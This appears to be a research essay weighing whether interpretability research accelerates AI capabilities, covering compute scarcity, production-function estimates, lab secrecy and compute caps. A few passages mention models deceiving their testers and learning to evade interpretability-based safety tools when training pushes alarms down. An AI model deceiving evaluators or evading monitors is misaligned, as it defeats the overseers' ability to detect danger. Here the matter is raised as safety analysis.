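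Diffuse influence would have to be large to matter much. In the model Tadepalli uses, making every AI researcher 10% more productive speeds up software progress by 5.4% (1.1^0.55 = 1.054). If software otherwise improves threefold a year and effective compute twelvefold, this brings the frontier forward by just over a week each year. Better intuitions from interpretability alone would probably have a smaller effect. But the bitter lesson doesn't help rule out that effect, because it concerns the methods people build into AI systems, not how researchers choose experiments.

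Interpretability research can also speed up capabilities through the people it trains. A participant in the 2024 discussion was confident that many young safety researchers choose mechanistic interpretability partly because it teaches skills that well-paid engineering jobs require. If they later take such jobs, safety funding will have paid to train capabilities researchers, even if their papers never helped capabilities work. Another participant thought that people who already like engineering might instead be drawn to interpretability, in which case many of them would have ended up in similar jobs anyway.

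### Findings that companies keep to themselves

The published cases leave out whatever AI companies have found and not released. By early 2023, Olah had explained that Anthropic regards no area of research as safe to publish by default. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Careful review withholds the findings that would count most strongly against the reply, so the missing cases are not a random sample.

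If outsiders learn of only a fraction *d* of the large advances, the upper bound becomes 3/(*dn*). With a thousand papers and *d* = 0.1, it rises from 0.3% to 3%.

Recent disclosures confirm that companies have valuable methods they do not publish:

- Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December 2026, noting that laboratories rarely share such data.
- The charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best that Anthropic had released.
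- IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. McCandlish accepted that revealing the compute figures would cost Anthropic some of its competitive advantage.

None of this shows how Anthropic's researchers found their improvements. Davidson asks companies to publish data on how fast their algorithms improve, but testing the bitter lesson reply would also require them to disclose which improvements began with interpretability research.

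The testimony is also weak evidence. The 2024 sceptic offered only an impression and said it was not possible to go into detail, which may hint at inside knowledge. The post's author asked how sure the sceptic was that they would have heard if interpretability had led to a large training improvement. In the 2023 discussion, one participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities, while another thought the team probably chose its research with almost full autonomy. Neither cited evidence from inside the company.

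A defender can use the gap between open and closed models to limit how much secrecy could be hiding. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lead of six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated for cyber capabilities is worth a factor of

12^(6.5/12) ≈ 3.8

On this estimate, the leading companies' total advantage over their followers, including extra compute, is less than fourfold. A secret tenfold gain from interpretability would be hard to reconcile with that. But the real advantage is probably larger, because the leaders' unreleased models are stronger than the ones in the comparison, and followers can train on the leaders' outputs without knowing their methods. Secrecy also hides improvements that came from theory or from trial and error, so it is not in itself a reason to think that interpretability's share of the hidden gains is higher than its share of the published ones,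 though it does make everyone's estimate of that share less certain.

### If it is too weak for capabilities, why would it help safety?

If the reply is right that understanding a network's internals does little for people who want to improve it, that understanding may do little for safety researchers too. Potts, who defends interpretability on almost every other point, concedes that he has no safety success to cite. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing post-training and the system prompt (standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause.

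Hobbhahn answered this kind of objection in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022). If a tool reveals that a system is dangerous, the system's developers can act at once, for example by switching it off. They would still have to turn what they learned into a better design to make the system more capable. Hobbhahn also argued that capabilities researchers do not need to understand a network, because they can try a change and see whether their chosen score improves. Safety researchers have no equivalent score, because a model that behaves well in tests may have learned the right goal or may be deceiving its testers, and behaviour alone may not reveal which.

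These answers explain how a tool could help safety while adding little to capabilities, and they fit the record of probes, which detect concepts well but steer models badly. Amodei similarly argues that because people cannot see inside models, they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour or to find definitive evidence of it. But the lack of a score also makes it hard to know whether a safety tool works. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers who train a model until the tool stops raising alarms risk teaching the model to evade the tool.

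The claim that safety has fewer substitutes is open to dispute. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an August 2023 forum post, argues that whatever people want to use interpretability for, they can probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, the post's author would expect ordinary prompting to deserve most of the credit. The post puts the field at level two on an eight-level scale of interpretability, where only the top two levels would help against deception. Potts too would rely mainly on adversarial tests of behaviour for now, if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

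If safety requires understanding nearly all of a network, interpretability could help capabilities first. The researchers who discovered attention sinks understood only a small part of a network, and developers could already use what they found. Proving that a network contains no deception would require nearly complete understanding, but finding one instance of deception requires much less. So whether capabilities or safety benefits first depends on whether safety researchers need a guarantee or just a warning. The forum post predicts that interpretability good enough for safety could also help capabilities. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter who aims for such deep understanding compared the situation to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for building reactors and bombs.

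Capabilities research also has many more people ready to use whatever interpretability researchers publish, but with so many people, someone might have made the same improvement without the finding. Suppose each researcher has a 0.1% chance of developing an improvement within a year after reading a paper, and a 0.02% chance without it. The paper's effect on the chance that at least one person succeeds is then:

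| Researchers in the field | With the paper | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 45 points |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 14 points |

In this invented example, a field a hundred times as large gains less than twice as much from the paper, and a medium-sized field gains the most. The result depends on how likely people are to find the improvement on their own. If that chance were close to zero, the largest field would benefit most. This is the worry with a deep insight that nobody is likely to reach by trial and error.

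The sceptic in the 2024 discussion thought that interpretability, despite the lack of spillover so far, would probably start to help capabilities as it improved, but was unsure whether it would ever help more than working on capabilities directly. Based on the bitter lesson, the sceptic judged that mechanistic understanding had historically underperformed as a research strategy in machine learning, but thought that sufficiently good understanding might change that.

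## Does the reply weaken when compute or data becomes scarce?

Sutton qualified his lesson by noting that human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance" if the computation available to researchers were constant. A critic can argue that the reply holds only while compute grows quickly. In late 2026 compute is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, but much faster than in most of the decades Sutton wrote about, so the case he described does not apply yet. A substantial slowdown would weaken the reply, because each improvement would bring the frontier forward by more time, and trial and error would take longer to find the same improvement without help from interpretability.

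### How scarce compute is

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown faster, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

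Sutton's argument depends on how much compute grows over a period slightly longer than a research project. Over 18 months, for example, compute growing 2.5-fold a year roughly quadruples, whereas under Moore's law alone it would grow by a factor of 1.7. By this measure, the bitter lesson should apply more strongly now than it did to chess and speech research in the last century.

However, much of the recent growth in compute comes from increased spending, which has limits. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year, which no company could finance today. *The Economics of Recursive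 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists electric power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on future compute.

Unlike slower growth, a shortage can occur while supply is growing fast, because people may still want more compute than they can get. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Memory chips are also in short supply. A laboratory short of compute has to choose between serving customers and running experiments, so its researchers may face a shortage even in a year when the company's total compute triples. Newer chips help more with serving customers than with running experiments. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

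Chinese laboratories come closest to a lasting shortage of compute, because US export controls keep the most advanced chips from them. About 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, a sign that legal supply falls short of demand.

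### How much text is left

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion plausible. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation puts the date at around 2028. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic (written by other models). Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the text roughly doubles each year. It would grow from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in about three years.

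Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data already reduces the gains from scaling up pretraining. Progress continued at the same pace in 2025 because of other techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Synthetic text helps, but training on it alone often gives worse results than training on a mixture that includes human writing. Forethought also expects data quality to become harder to improve once it reaches the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter existing text or pay experts for demonstrations, but after that an AI system has to construct better examples than any it has seen.

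Scarce data affects the reply differently from scarce compute. Researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment, so they can still search by trial and error when text is scarce. But they gain less from larger pretraining runs, which makes P1 (the premise that most progress comes from compute, data and general methods) less true. Knowing which examples a model still needs also becomes more valuable. Interpretability tools might supply that knowledge, though sparse autoencoders have so far shown no clear advantage over simple classifiers for sorting data.

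### Two ways understanding could help

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a year and 5% of them find an improvement. If better understanding raises the success rate to 8%, the laboratory finds three more improvements a year. With compute for only 50 experiments, it would find only 1.5 more, so scarcity halves the absolute gain from understanding.

But the laboratory's pace rises by 60% in both cases, from 5 to 8 improvements or from 2.5 to 4. People who worry about spillover worry about losing time, so the pace matters more to them than the number of improvements.

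Now suppose that understanding lets researchers work out three improvements a year without testing alternatives. These three add 60% to the pace of a laboratory that finds five others through experiments, and 120% to the pace of one that finds only 2.5 because of scarcity. In this case, scarcity makes understanding more important.

Economists describe the difference with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

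effective research = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute used for research, L is research labour, γ sets their relative importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, and the two are substitutes. If σ is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and they are complements. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Tadepalli uses. His model therefore assumes that σ is 1 and can't be used to determine whether it is actually higher or lower.

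The table shows what happens if γ is ½, K and L start equal, and a laboratory then loses half its compute. Before the cut, 1% more labour or 1% more useful experiments would each have raised effective research by 0.50%.

| σ | Extra labour needed to make up for the lost compute | Effect of 1% more labour after the cut | Effect of 1% more useful experiments after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 62% | 0.60% | 0.40% |
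| 1 | 100% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 (complements) | No amount is enough | 0.33% | 0.67% |

Understanding could add to either labour or compute in the formula. A researcher who can predict a result without running the experiment does the work of several, which amounts to more labour. A researcher who records activations during a failed run, and so learns why it failed, gets more out of each experiment. After a cut in compute, the first kind of understanding matters more if labour and compute are substitutes, and the second matters more if they are complements. So even evidence that labour can't replace compute would not show that scarcity makes interpretability harmless.

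### Conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assumed that each laboratory picks the cheapest mix of labour and compute. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory should use more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

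One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading models. If so, each experiment needs more compute as models grow. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

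The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody knows whether it did. Calculating compute prices another way lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the Cunningham paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

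The disagreement depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's example, researchers who can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs can do a thousand times as many experiments. μP, which lets developers transfer settings from small models to much larger ones, made this kind of extrapolation more reliable. It came mainly from mathematics, not interpretability, but it shows what kind of insight would matter most to a laboratory with little compute.

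### Improvements that appear only in large runs

Scale dependence leads to the opposite prediction from Sutton's condition. If some improvements help only large models, a laboratory with less compute will find fewer of them and gain less from those it finds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a calculation by Gundlach and colleagues in which pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which is less than half as fast in logarithmic terms. Forethought similarly suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant.

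Davidson thinks the effect is smaller, and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the 2026 algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ operations and measure how much compute the 2025 algorithms need to match it. If they need 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, so most of the improvement remains even without more compute.

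This answer is convincing for a pause of about a year but less reassuring for a longer one. If Davidson's figures held every year, three years at constant compute would bring a 16-fold gain instead of a 37-fold one.

The usefulness of inspection also depends partly on scale, because scaling has kept producing new faults, such as outlier features and runaway attention scores. If models stop growing, researchers will have fewer such faults to find and fix.

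The most pessimistic forecasts come from a model in which research depends only on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months.

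1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. The positive number β makes ideas harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. In the long run, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E, in percentage terms.
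3. If E and C grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use nearly the same algorithms at several sizes. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, although the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. They then forecast time horizons using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, models can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

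These forecasts support the idea that compute drives progress, but they can't show whether understanding could replace compute, because the main model leaves out research labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the model, and a slowdown in compute then matters less if labour keeps growing. That version looks more relevant now that AI automation is adding research labour.

### What one finding is worth in a slowdown

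When effective compute grows more slowly (a lower G), the same efficiency gain *g* brings the frontier forward by more time. Take a finding that makes training 1.3 times as efficient:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in software | G | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12 | 5.5 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6 | 7.6 |
| None | 3-fold | 3 | 12 |
| None | 1.7-fold (half as fast) | 1.7 | 25 |

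The same finding is worth more than four times as many weeks in the last row as in the first. Other teams would also take longer to rediscover it. If they would have found the improvement after six months of experiments, halving the number they can run each month would stretch that to about a year. Other work would therefore have produced a smaller share of the gain, which weakens the reply on the factor where it was strongest for induction heads and attention sinks.

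The table overstates how much time a scale-dependent finding would take away, because it assumes that *g* stays at 1.3, and such a finding would gain less in smaller runs. The slowdown also adds much more time than one ordinary finding takes away. The four-year delay in the forecast for one-month tasks is about eight times the 25 weeks in the last row.

### What laboratories with less compute did

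If scarcity made people turn to understanding their models, Chinese laboratories should show it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model that year on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Its engineers had the chips compute while they exchanged data, and did many of the calculations in an 8-bit format. Outliers in the activations are a main obstacle to using 8 bits, so the engineers gave each group of 128 activations its own scale. They balanced the load on the model's experts by raising or lowering each expert's score according to how many tokens it had received.

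DeepSeek's best-known invention, multi-head latent attention, stores keys and values in compressed form to save memory. According to Liang, a young researcher had the idea after studying how attention designs had evolved, and a team then needed several months to make it work. The idea came from understanding published designs, not a trained network's internals.

Moonshot's work on Muon, hybrid attention and QK-Clip was similar, and Alibaba's Qwen team found its attention gate mainly by search. Qwen's sparse autoencoders are the clearest example of a Chinese developer investing in interpretability tools, but the team built them for finished models.

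Scarcity seems to have led these Chinese companies mainly to engineering and search, with some monitoring of model internals when a training run was failing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have far more compute, do much of the world's interpretability research, largely for safety. The comparison is weak evidence, because the leading American companies keep most of their efficiency work secret. The Chinese companies could also read everyone else's publications, whereas a shortage that affected all laboratories at once would leave fewer new results to borrow.

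### A new "age of research"

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known version of the scarcity argument. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He argued that pretraining data is finite and that a hundred times more compute would not transform everything. He thought research needs some compute but not necessarily the largest amount available, and pointed out that no experiment in the transformer paper had used more than 64 chips.

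Events in 2026 only partly support Sutskever's view that ideas matter more again. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, so scaling could still produce more progress than he suggested. But Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, which fits Sutskever's view. Sutskever also has a vested interest in this view, since his company has much less compute than its largest rivals.

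Even if Sutskever is right about a return to research, that research need not involve interpretability. In the earlier age of research, people found Adam, residual connections and the transformer mostly through mathematics, tests of behaviour and trial and error. But Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. Nobody knows how to fix that, and a fix could be worth far more than any ordinary refinement. Studying what networks learn is one plausible way to look for one, so a deep interpretability result would be most dangerous to publish if it concerned generalisation.

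### Caps on compute for capabilities work

Compute could also become scarce for capabilities research if governments or companies limit it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let an independent auditor check the figures, and shift some compute away from capabilities research. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year.

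Whether interpretability would count as capabilities research depends on how strictly someone reads the definitions. Larsen and Dean include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. But they describe the exempt category as research with minimal capabilities externalities. A study that explains attention sinks would count as capabilities research under the first definition. If the reply is correct, most interpretability papers would be exempt under the second, so companies would have a reason to cite the bitter lesson when they classify their work.

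In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather classify harmless work as capabilities work than miss harmful work. They exempt "narrow safety activities", which would probably include a probe that detects deception. A broad study of how transformers learn is harder to classify. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This could exempt interpretability research that advances capabilities, because the compute a study uses is a poor guide to how much its findings would help someone else. The researchers who found attention sinks, for example, worked largely with models that other people had already trained.

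A cap would probably increase interpretability's effect on capabilities. In the illustration, compute for capabilities research falls by 70%. In Tadepalli's model, this alone would slow software progress to about 58% of its former speed, so a given efficiency gain would save more time. Interpretability might also receive more compute, and companies would have a strong incentive to get more out of each remaining experiment.

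A rule that let companies use only models several months old for AI research would do less than a compute cap to raise the value of saving experiments, because it would restrict AI labour but not compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as such lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Under the limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses, a more efficient method could help a company reach the limit sooner but not cross it, though the company could still improve the model through reinforcement learning.

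Auditors would also have trouble detecting spillover from interpretability under a compute cap. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects they have classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each one uses. This is a sensible way to catch a large, falsely labeled training run, but it would seldom select a study that uses little compute and whose findings make the next run more efficient.
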